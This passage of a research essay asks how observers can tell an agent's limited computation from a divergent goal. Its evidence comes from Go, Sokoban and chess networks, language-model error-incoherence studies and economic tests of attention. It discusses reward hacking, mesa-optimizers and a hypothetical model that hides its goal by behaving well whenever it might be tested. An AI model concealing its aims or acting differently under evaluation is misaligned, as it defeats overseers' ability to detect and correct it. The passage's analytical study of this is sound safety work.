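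An agent that discounts by a constant factor never reverses a preference merely because time has passed, but any other form of discounting can lead to reversals. For example, an agent with a horizon of four moves may start a line of play and abandon it two moves later, when a loss six moves from the start comes within its horizon. Such a reversal is evidence against discounting by a constant factor, but it doesn't show whether the agent can't see past its horizon or doesn't care about anything beyond it.

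One could separate these two explanations by varying delay and difficulty independently. If each side has only one sensible reply, reading twelve moves ahead means examining about twelve positions. With twenty plausible moves at each turn, reading four moves ahead means examining up to 20⁴, or 160,000. An agent that doesn't care about distant losses should ignore a loss at the end of the forced line and avoid one in the complicated position. An agent short of computation should do the opposite, if its limit is on the number of positions it can examine. That condition is a normative assumption too. A planner that always stops at four moves would behave just like the agent that doesn't care.

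### A short-sighted agent read as a noisy one

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much using the wrong model of an agent worsens inferences about its reward. They simulated agents with various biases and known rewards, then calculated what an observer would infer from the agents' behaviour, once with the correct model of the bias and once with the noise model at β = 10.

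One of their environments is a slippery grid with holes to avoid and two cells that give a reward. An agent that plans no more than four steps ahead can find only the nearer reward, so it goes there even if the other reward is much larger. A noisy agent that plans well would go there only if the distant reward was not much larger. Someone using the noise model would therefore infer that the agent doesn't value the distant cell much more than the near one. But the agent may value it far more and not plan far enough ahead to find it.

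Across small random environments and a driving simulation, an observer using the noise model did worse than if it had ignored the agent's behaviour. The measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward. With four equally likely rewards, an observer who ignores the behaviour gives each a probability of 1/4 and has a log loss of about 1.39. An observer who becomes confident in a wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of only 1% has a log loss of about 4.6.

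An observer with the correct model of an agent can learn more about its goal from mistakes than from good decisions. In the driving simulation, a driver with one of four possible rewards had to merge into traffic. Drivers that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward they had, so the observer learned almost nothing (its log loss was 1.383). Drivers that planned only three or five steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if their reward gave enough weight to speed, and otherwise merged normally. The observer's log loss was 0.690 for drivers that planned three steps ahead and 0.824 for those that planned five.

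An imperfect model of the agent's bias can still help. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who used the noise model. Treating a short planning horizon as a steep discount rate, or the reverse, also gave better results than assuming noise. These results are compatible with the theorem about wrong discount rates, which requires exactly the right optimal policies. Chan and colleagues measured how much probability the observer gave to the right reward, and an approximate model can score well on average without recovering those policies exactly.

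The simulated agents followed the modelled biases exactly. Chan and colleagues chose simulations partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they would have had nothing to check the inferred reward against. A developer diagnosing a trained policy has a similar problem. The experiments suggest that it is worth identifying the type of limit, even roughly, before inferring a goal, but they don't show how to do that for an agent whose limit and goal are both unknown.

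### What a few assumptions buy

Calling an agent's mistakes random adds very little unless one also restricts how the errors are distributed. Suppose an agent adds a random error to the value of each action and picks the action with the highest total. Two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.5. The better action has no error, and the worse action has an error of +0.6 nine times out of ten and −5.4 otherwise. The agent then picks the worse action 90% of the time, although the errors average zero. Other error distributions could produce any other rate, whatever the two actions are worth.

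Economists have developed a stricter account of mistakes. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that the usual records of people's choices don't separate what they want from what they notice. Richer records also include facts the chooser may have missed, such as which move would have won. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, use such records to test whether apparent mistakes could result from a sensible trade-off between the benefits of information and the effort or computation needed to get it. They assume that the agent makes the best choice it can with the information it gathers. The choices fit this account for a given utility function if they meet two conditions.

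The first condition is that no wholesale swap of one action for another would raise utility. Take all the cases in which the agent chose a, and suppose that it had chosen b in every one of them. For a goal with utility U, the condition requires

average of U(a) over those cases ≥ average of U(b) over the same cases,

for every action a that the agent takes and every alternative b.

Suppose a chess program sometimes sacrifices a knight for an attack, and wins 30% of the games in which it does. Retreating the knight in those positions would have won 60%. The program could double its wins in those games by following the rule "whenever you are about to sacrifice the knight, retreat it instead". Following this rule requires no further information, because the program has already chosen the sacrifice when the rule applies. So the program fails the test for the goal of winning, no matter how limited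 its computation is.

Many bad moves pass the test. Suppose that sacrificing wins 60% of the time in half of the positions and never in the rest, while retreating never wins in the first half and wins 50% of the time in the second. Always sacrificing wins 30%, always retreating wins 25%, and choosing correctly each time wins 55%. A program that always sacrifices falls 25 points short of the best possible result, but replacing every sacrifice with a retreat would make it worse. It could do better only by telling the two kinds of position apart, and that may require too much computation.

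The second condition is that the agent could not raise its expected total score by swapping its attention between two or more problems. Suppose that careful study finds the right move 90% of the time and a quick look finds it 60% of the time. An agent plays one game for 1 point and another for 10, and gets the points if it finds the right move. If it studies the 1-point game and only glances at the other, it can expect 0.9 + 6 = 6.9 points. Swapping the two would raise this to 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 points for the same total effort. The agent's choice is not sensible however much effort attention takes, unless the same study takes more effort when more is at stake.

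The two conditions exclude some of the explanations that remain possible under Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. If the agent passes for the goal of winning, and some swap would make it win less often, it fails for the goal of losing. But the agent always passes for a reward of zero for everything, since no swap can improve on it, and for a reward for making whatever move it makes. To exclude these, we have to assume that the goal concerns the outcome of the game. Even then, an agent can pass for both winning and capturing stones if capturing stones usually leads to a win.

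A failure shows how far a rival goal would have to differ from winning. If the chess program valued the sacrifice itself, it would make a sacrifice that lowered its chance of winning from 60% to 30% only if the sacrifice were worth at least 0.3 wins to it. That is a large value, so one should look for other reasons the program might have failed before accepting this explanation.

One such reason is bad calibration, a mismatch between the network's estimates and how often things happen. If the program wrongly estimates that the sacrifice wins 65% of the time, it will choose the sacrifice over a retreat that it correctly rates at 60%. It then fails the test even though it is trying to win. The test assumes that an agent draws correct conclusions from its information, so a failure may come from wrong beliefs rather than a different goal. KataGo's mistaken confidence in its rings is a real example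 of this error.

An agent can also fail because the test is badly designed. The alternative must be something the agent could do without further computation. If a strong chess engine picks a different replacement for the sacrifice in each position, the replacements depend on the engine's search, and almost any program would fail. The program itself should also play the rest of the game after the swap, since a move that wins for a stronger player may not win for this one. Finally, a program may have learned that sacrifices usually work because they usually did in training, and it will then fail on positions selected because sacrifices lose there.

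### An X-ray network as a costly learner

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, applied tests of this kind to CheXNeXt, a neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Only 1.3% of the images in its data are labelled "pneumonia", so the network's original developers gave errors on those images more weight in its loss function, the score that training reduces. Caplin and colleagues trained the network with three weights on the pneumonia cases, 400 times for each weight, and treated the loss function as the network's known utility.

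The network's predictions passed the test of making the best use of what it had learned, given the loss weights, so its confidence scores are misleading if read as probabilities. With a heavy weight on pneumonia, its scores for pneumonia are much higher than the images justify, because the loss penalizes a missed case more than a false alarm.

The network failed the next test, which was whether it learns as well as it can within a fixed capacity. Judged by the loss function of any of the three versions, the network would have done better with what it learned when trained with a lower weight on pneumonia. An observer could easily conclude that it wasn't minimising its loss function at all.

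Caplin and colleagues found that the results fit a model in which some ways of learning are more costly than others. With a lower weight on pneumonia, the network behaves as if learning more were worthwhile, which makes sense because the far more common healthy images then count for relatively more. The researchers call these costs "pseudo-costs", because they are inferred from the network's behaviour and may have nothing to do with the computation it uses. This is a weakness for diagnosing limited computation, because a cost that nobody can measure separately might reflect something else, including a pull towards a different objective.

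Caplin and colleagues also note that some machine-learning systems are consistently overconfident and would fail the tests for both models. They ask whether such a system has biased beliefs or is minimising a distorted version of its loss function. Similarly, a policy might be misjudging or might have a divergent goal, and failing the tests doesn't show which.

### Are trained agents easier to diagnose than people?

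One reply is that these results are mostly about people, and trained agents are easier cases. Developers know what reward they used in training, and they can copy the agent, rerun it from any position and change it. Caplin and colleagues make part of this argument themselves, noting that researchers know a machine's loss function and can alter it, but must infer a person's utility.

Knowing the training reward makes some goals much more likely than others, and it weakens the third step of the simplicity argument. The training procedure is a planner, since it takes a reward and produces a policy. For a network that learned Go by self-play, the procedure's code, its random seed and the rules of Go are together far shorter than a list of the network's weights, so a sensible pair might be among the shortest. But the degenerate pairs can use the same code to generate the policy, so they remain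 about as short.

This sensible pair also gives the same answer for every network. In the red-door example of Hubinger and colleagues, the pair of the training procedure and the reward for reaching doors explains the agent perfectly, by counting its interest in red things as a flaw in the planner. Concluding that the trained network itself pursues the training reward requires evidence that training would have corrected a network that pursued something else. For Go, millions of self-play games in which capturing more stones often doesn't lead to winning are good evidence of this, but training in which every door is red provides no such evidence for the door agent.

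Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already had a complete record of the agent's behaviour, so copying the agent would add nothing to it. Copies do help with the swap test. A researcher can return to every position in which the chess program sacrificed its knight, have a copy retreat the knight instead, and let the copy finish the game. If the program estimates its chances, the researcher can also check its calibration by comparing those estimates with the results. This is hardly possible with a human player.

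Retraining goes further, because it shows what the same planner does with other rewards. The observer in the theorem sees only the policy that the planner produced from the agent's actual reward, but developers can run the training procedure with several rewards and compare the resulting networks. For example, they could train some Go networks to win and others to capture stones, with the same design and amount of training, and record the mistakes each kind makes. If a suspect network makes the same mistakes as the networks trained to win, in positions where the two kinds play differently, that favours limited computation over a divergent goal.

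This comparison depends on the assumption that the suspect network errs in the same way as the networks trained for the comparison. The assumption is easier to check for networks than for people, because developers can train more networks with known rewards and see whether the method classifies them correctly. The suspect may still differ from all of them, especially if its training was unusual. A network trained to win may also have learned to value captures for their own sake, which would make it a poor example of a limited player that aims to win.

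Researchers can also look inside a trained agent. Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice's poker hand and imagine reading the program that makes her decision. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if that chance is below one half. Both call in this hand, but the first program's goal is clearly to win the money and the second's is for Bob to win. This is clear only because the variables have accurate names, such as "win probability". A trained network has no such names, so researchers would need separate evidence that some part of it estimates the chance of winning and not, for example, the number of stones it will capture.

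## Random and systematic errors in repeated attempts

A trained network may answer the same problem differently from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed using this variation to distinguish two kinds of failure. They expect a model that pursues the wrong outcome to fail in the same way every time, and a "hot mess" with no consistent aim to fail in different ways. But an agent that can't find the right answer can also make the same mistake every time, so a consistent error doesn't have to come from a divergent goal.

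### Splitting the error

Suppose that a question has several options. An answer can be written as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let y be the correct answer in this form, f the answer on one attempt, and f̄ the average over many attempts. The average squared error splits into two parts:

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖².

The first part, the squared bias, measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. The second, the variance, measures how widely individual attempts scatter around their average.

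If a question has three options and the first is correct, the correct answer can be written as y = (1, 0, 0). A model that always picks the second option has the average answer (0, 1, 0), so its squared bias is 1² + 1² = 2 and its variance is 0. A model that picks each option equally often at random has the average answer (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so its squared bias is (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² ≈ 0.67. Each guess is as far from that average as the correct answer is, so the variance is also about 0.67.

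**Error-incoherence** is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors),

with both sums taken over all the questions in a test. It is 0 for the model that always picks the same wrong option. Even pure guessing scores only 0.5, because a guesser's average answer is also wrong.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version of the score based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance. They found the same general patterns with both versions, but individual scores can differ a lot. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) calculated that guessing evenly among three options scores 0.94 in the Kullback–Leibler version.

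### What Hägele and colleagues found

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also repaired software on SWE-bench and answered safety questions, such as ones about being disconnected.

Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. On GPQA and MMLU, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt. On SWE-bench, an "answer" was the list of tests the model's code passed, and the target was to pass them all.

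The clearest result, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model wrote more reasoning before answering. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took.

The effect of model size was mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, treating longer reasoning as a sign of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, with a lot of noise. It also rose on the hardest questions in the Gemma 3 family, but not in Llama 3.

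The researchers had o4-mini answer every GPQA question 320 times and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. As the mathematics predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the number averaged, and the bias stayed the same. This makes the score hard to interpret. If the even guesser averages ten guesses at a time, its squared bias is still 0.67 but its variance drops to 0.067, so its error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.09. That would look like consistent pursuit of a wrong outcome, although the guesser has no goal.

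### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is a list of four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A makes the function curve 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The researchers generated 20,000 paths of 4,096 short steps and trained networks of between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. They then let each network take 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points, and measured bias and variance where it ended up.

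Bias fell sharply as network size increased, while variance fell more slowly. Hägele and colleagues conclude that as networks grow, they learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

A critical essay, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to aim at something else. The experiment is a fairly clear case in which bias measures limited ability. Every path in the training data came from an optimizer heading for the same point, so nothing taught the small networks to head anywhere else. They followed the correct path for a while, then lost it and stalled.

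Variance here also means something different, the spread across starting points rather than across repeated attempts at one problem. The networks always produced their most probable output, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place.

### A larger share of a smaller error

Error-incoherence doesn't depend on how large the error is. The critical essay describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that such a model would still be safer than one with mostly consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and over time. That may be true of two models that fail equally often, but a small model and a large one rarely do.

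Graham and colleagues used invented answers to show how much accuracy affects error-incoherence. In the version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a model that gives the correct answer on 8 of 9 attempts scores 1.000, and a model that gives the same wrong answer on 8 of 9 attempts scores 0.125. Both depart from their usual answer equally often. The scores differ because the average answer in this version puts almost all its weight on the most common option. If that option is correct, the bias almost vanishes, and the formula counts the whole error as variance. The problem remains with squared error, which gives 0.89 and 0.11 for the same two models.

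Over a whole test in which each attempt is a single letter, the score is roughly

(attempts that depart from the model's usual answer) / (attempts that miss the correct answer).

Suppose a small model usually gets 60 of 100 questions right, but slips on each of these one time in ten, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 40. On one pass through the test, it averages 6 slips and 46 errors in total, for an error-incoherence of 6/46 ≈ 0.13. A larger model usually gets 90 questions right, slips on each of these one time in twenty, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 10. It averages 4.5 slips and 14.5 errors, for an error-incoherence of 0.31. This is more than twice the small model's, even though the larger model's answers are more consistent.

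This seems to have happened in the real data. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, using four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, and the same was true on GPQA. So the larger models were more consistent, even where variance made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

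Sohl-Dickstein calls the relationship between incoherence and size complex, but points out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the paper's three settings. One was the imitation of an optimizer, and the other was a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The survey rankings reflect how people perceive them, which is weak evidence about how a trained network fails.

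### Consistent errors without a divergent goal

A model with a divergent goal may well make consistent errors, but it is much less safe to infer a divergent goal from consistent errors. The model may have learned a false fact, or it may misjudge one type of position, as KataGo does with rings of stones. If the answer key lists the wrong option, a model that always gives the right one is also marked as consistently wrong, with a squared bias of 2 and no variance. Hägele and colleagues assume in their calculations that the labels contain no errors.

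Any policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation also has zero variance, however little computation it uses. In the coin example, the short-sighted winner and the coin collector always take the action that is less likely to win, the first by mistake and the second by preference. Both have a squared bias of 2 and an error-incoherence of 0. The random player has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The method therefore separates the random player from the other two, but it can't distinguish the short-sighted winner's limited computation from the coin collector's divergent goal.

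For the same reason, the score depends on how one runs a network. If a Go network always plays its most probable move, all its error in a position is bias. If the same network samples moves from its own probabilities, some of that error becomes variance. One could look for variation in the deterministic version by rotating the board, since the best move rotates with it. A mistake that disappears in some rotations is probably not part of a goal, although a mistake that remains in every rotation could still be a blind spot.

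Hägele and colleagues recognise that bias has more than one source, and divide it further:

BIAS = BIAS_MESA + BIAS_SPEC.

BIAS_SPEC is the gap between the objective used in training and the one the designers intended. BIAS_MESA is the average gap between the model's behaviour and the training objective. If developers reward a Go network for captures when they really want wins, the games it loses by capturing fall under BIAS_SPEC. If they reward it only for wins and it still captures too often, those losses fall under BIAS_MESA. BIAS_MESA therefore doesn't distinguish a network that values captures for their own sake from one that can't work out that those captures lose the game, and a diagnosis has to separate these two explanations.

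Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their own tasks were not significantly misspecified. They worry that BIAS_SPEC would be the largest source of error in other settings, because more capable models should make fewer errors of the other kinds while still following a bad objective. They therefore recommend more work on problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

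They also note that their method requires a clear target, such as a correct letter or a passed test, so it is hard to apply to hidden or open-ended goals. The critical essay adds that they almost rule out a model that deliberately conceals its goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would show up as bias, since it consistently brings about an unwanted outcome. But the bias would appear only if the test included situations in which the model acts on its concealed goal, so a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test would not show it.

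### Does longer reasoning cause inconsistency?

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty may explain why their errors are less consistent when they reason for longer. A model may fail an easy question only when it has learned something false, which makes its errors consistent. If the question is hard, the model may have to guess, and its errors then vary between attempts.

To control for question difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts at each GPQA question at the median length for that question, and split SWE-bench attempts the same way by number of actions. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate. Both groups contain the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the difference.

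Longer reasoning still might not cause the inconsistency. An attempt may run long because the model is uncertain between two answers, and that uncertainty would explain both the length and the inconsistency. Plausible short arguments may also be easier to find for one option than for the others, while long arguments can lead to any of them.

Hägele and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning directly. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy on GPQA rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone made answers inconsistent, error-incoherence should have risen. On some other tasks, however, longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to go back and correct itself. An unusually long attempt is therefore better read as a sign that the model finds the question difficult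 than as proof that thinking longer confuses it.

We have a more direct reason to expect variation to build up when an agent takes many actions. A small early difference changes the situation the agent faces next, and if nothing corrects it, the attempts become increasingly different. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging over attempts can rarely correct this, because an agent acting in the world usually can't return to the starting state and try again.

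### Varied answers

Variance is also an unreliable sign that a model has no goal. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent is to choose at random, so a player that wants to win will vary its moves. A model may also vary its answers because it has no preference among them. In experiments cited by Graham and colleagues, language models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and seemed to favour some countries with a certain probability. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Answers can also vary because a question is ambiguous and the model interprets it differently on different attempts.

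An agent could also pursue a different goal on each attempt. For example, a Go policy might decide at random, before the first move, whether to play for the win or for captures. Its play would vary greatly between games, but it would pursue a single aim within each game. A co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI* conceded, in a comment on the critical essay, that "coherence" was a confusing name because the paper doesn't measure whether errors within one attempt are consistent with each other. The later version uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

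Even when an agent has one stable goal, its attempts can vary for reasons that call for different remedies. During a long programming task, it may lose track of an instruction it read at the beginning, fail to look up a fact it needs, or weigh two conflicting requirements differently each time. Repeating the instruction just before the critical decision would help only with the first problem, so a developer could use changes like this to find out which problem an agent has.

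Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with clear answers or high stakes to try to exclude ambiguity and indifference. They collected 20 answers to each question from every model and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into incompatible positions. They then used the group sizes to calculate the effective number of equally common positions a model takes on a question. The average was 1.06 for 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 2.4 for a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained to write insecure code. When asked 20 times who it was, this version gave five incompatible identities.

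Researchers use such models as examples of AI systems with bad goals, and usually count how often they give harmful answers. A model that contradicts itself this much is hard to describe as pursuing any one goal, so repeated attempts give useful evidence here against a stable divergent goal. The insecure-code model also scored 16 percentage points lower than the original on a test of school mathematics, so reduced ability may account for some of the contradictions. But several other specially trained models contradicted themselves without such a drop in score.

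Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may also favour the ordinary models, because the answers they consider clear are largely the ones those models learned in training. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model is coherent.

### Which errors more attempts can fix

In a blog post about their paper, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Sohl-Dickstein later apologised for how hastily they had written the post, but still regards the effect of longer tasks as "extremely robust". He also argues that patterns measured in small systems often extend to much larger ones. That argument is weaker for the effect of model size, which differed between experiments and depends on the measure used.

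For diagnosing a policy, the variance of repeated attempts is less useful than how an amplified version built from them would perform. Suppose the amplified version samples many answers and returns the most common one. One model picks the correct option 50% of the time and the two wrong options 30% and 20% of the time. Another picks the correct option 30% of the time and the wrong options 50% and 20% of the time. Both have a variance of 0.62, but with enough samples, amplification makes the first model almost always right and the second almost always wrong.

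The variance alone doesn't show whether more attempts would help, because that also depends on whether the most common answer is correct. If it is, the policy can already find the right answer but does so unreliably, and using more computation to repeat the attempt and take the most common answer will remove most of its errors. That fits a bounded optimizer, but it would also fit a bundle of habits that produces the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

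If a policy's most common answer is wrong, repeating the same procedure will mostly repeat the mistake. The policy may still lack computation, because a deeper search or a longer line of reasoning could reach an answer that no number of short attempts would find. Testing this requires giving each attempt more computation and checking whether the systematic error shrinks.

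## What more computation changes, outside and inside the network

The direct way to test whether a policy is limited by computation is to keep the network's weights fixed, let it compute for longer on the same problem, and record which outcomes improve. The added computation must not bring in the intended goal from outside. Search that picks moves by how likely they are to win fails this condition, because it makes even a random player win more. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can instead run for extra steps before it acts. A language model can write more reasoning, or choose among its own answers by its own judgement.

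### What each explanation predicts

For the stone-grabbing Go policy, the predictions from the first section come to this:

| Explanation | Games won | Stones captured |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimizer of winning | Rise, first where the losing line is short | Fall where capturing loses |
| Divergent goal of capturing | Rise only as far as captures win games, and may fall | Rise |
| Bundle of habits | No steady change | No steady change |

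Many results fit more than one row. If capturing leads to a win in most of the test positions, a rise in wins could come from either a policy that aims at captures or one that aims at winning. If nothing changes, the network may be unable to use the extra computation. For example, a network without a memory gives the same output however often it runs on the same position, whatever its goal. Wins may fall because the policy aims at captures and is getting better at them, or because it aims at winning but reasons badly when it runs for longer.

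Even an agent that only follows habits may improve a little with more computation, if its reactions take several rounds to settle. So it helps to also look inside the network, and to score the policy on both goals in positions where they conflict.

### Sokoban with time to think

The cleanest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), using a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has 1.29 million weights and runs its three recurrent layers three times for each move. The reward was −0.1 for every move, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and +10 for finishing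 the level. Training lasted about 2 billion moves.

To add computation, the researchers showed the network the same picture of the board several times at the start of a level and discarded the moves it chose. These "thinking steps" gave the network no new information, and nothing outside the network ranked its options. The trained network solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. (A later paper from the same group attributes the 4.7% to ten repeats of the first picture, so the exact number of steps is unclear.)

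The gain was larger on levels with long solutions. In levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the network without the extra steps put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the others. So more computation led it to give up a quick reward for a larger one later. This is evidence against one rival goal, getting some box onto a target as soon as possible, but not against the goal of filling as many targets as possible, because filling all of them also finishes the level.

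### Plans inside the Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a similar network. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a feature from a network's internal activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto it, and from which direction. Together, the predictions for all squares trace routes from boxes to targets. Probes that read the activations did far better than those given only the board, so the network had computed much of the route itself. The predictions also improved during five thinking steps.

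A network can contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the activations to test whether the agent used what the probes detected. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then changed the activations so that the probes would output "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. Edits based on untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% of the walking levels and 4.1% of the pushing levels.

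These were simple handmade levels. On difficult standard ones, Taufeeque and colleagues changed a box's direction to the one they had chosen in 49.3% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the other directions worked. The rates differed because the network resisted edits that would have got a box stuck. When they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This recovery is better evidence about the goal than the plan alone, since the network returned to solving the level from an internal state that training had probably never produced.

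The network also took extra time to compute without being forced to. It sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every move reduced its reward by 0.1. Giving it six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. In versions where standing still was penalized less than moving, the network stood still more often. The probes' accuracy score rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 at comparable times outside them, which suggests that circling is more than a habit that training attached to hard-looking boards. This behavior fits the description of a bounded optimizer well, because the network gives up reward for time and uses that time to improve its plan.

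The timing of these abilities during training is also consistent with this. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies benefited reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could decode plans from them.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds a plan:

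1. It starts short pieces of a route at the boxes and at the targets.
2. It extends each piece square by square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target.
3. Where a piece runs into an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and erases the last few squares.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one is left.

Their interventions support this account. When they erased the memory of the 59 groups of activations that hold the routes, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other groups reduced it by 10.5%. They also made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, and the network then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

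### What a plan leaves open about the goal

The 2025 paper presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. The more cautious 2024 paper looked for a separate estimate of each plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. The 2025 paper treats the strength of the activations along a route as that estimate. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the same activations both the plan and its evaluation, so it is harder to identify the network's objective separately from its behavior.

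On this reading, the network's values differ from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each move, but the strength of a route doesn't depend on its length. The network still tends to take short routes because their pieces meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They call the difference benign, and it is very mild.

It also shows a limit of the added-computation test. Once the network has settled on the longer path, that path suppresses the shorter one, so further thinking steps might not correct the choice. An observer could then conclude that the network has no preference for shorter paths, when it has only learned a fast procedure that usually finds them.

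Evidence of planning makes a shortage of computation a plausible explanation for a policy's losses, because a planner can run out of time. But a planner can have any goal. A coin collector that had to look ahead to find the coins would also form plans that improved with time. In Sokoban, we know a little more about the goal because the routes grow backwards from the target squares. Even so, the targets had the same colour in every training level, so a network whose goal was to put boxes on squares of that colour would build the same plans, as in the red-door example.

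### A chess network that finds the move and plays another

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-style chess program, without search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't.

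They looked for traces of the third move in the best line, counting both players' moves. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the activations for one square from that run into a run on the original board, and measured the effect on the right first move. Replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands, in one of the later layers, reduced the odds of the right move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most important unrelated square would have lowered it to about 37%. A probe could also predict the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

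Later studies extend this result. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies a lot between positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that it works on several lines in parallel.

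Jenner and colleagues had included only puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at failures. For each layer, they decoded the move the network would choose if it stopped there, which amounts to varying the computation inside a single pass. In a tournament between these versions, the one that stopped after the first layer rated 609 Elo and the full network 2,268, so more layers help overall. But they also found 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

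The look-ahead still worked, since the third move was present in the activations and affected the choice. In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The last layers shifted towards safe positions. When Sandmann and colleagues edited one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edit raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network also failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before.

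The simplest explanation for the network's missed wins is that a habit of playing safe moves, which usually win games, overrides a correct calculation in unusual positions. Someone who saw only the moves, or even the moves and the look-ahead, might instead diagnose a divergent goal, because the network finds a win but consistently chooses safety. Two results count against that diagnosis. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. The researchers also ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so training on such positions would have pushed the network towards the solution.

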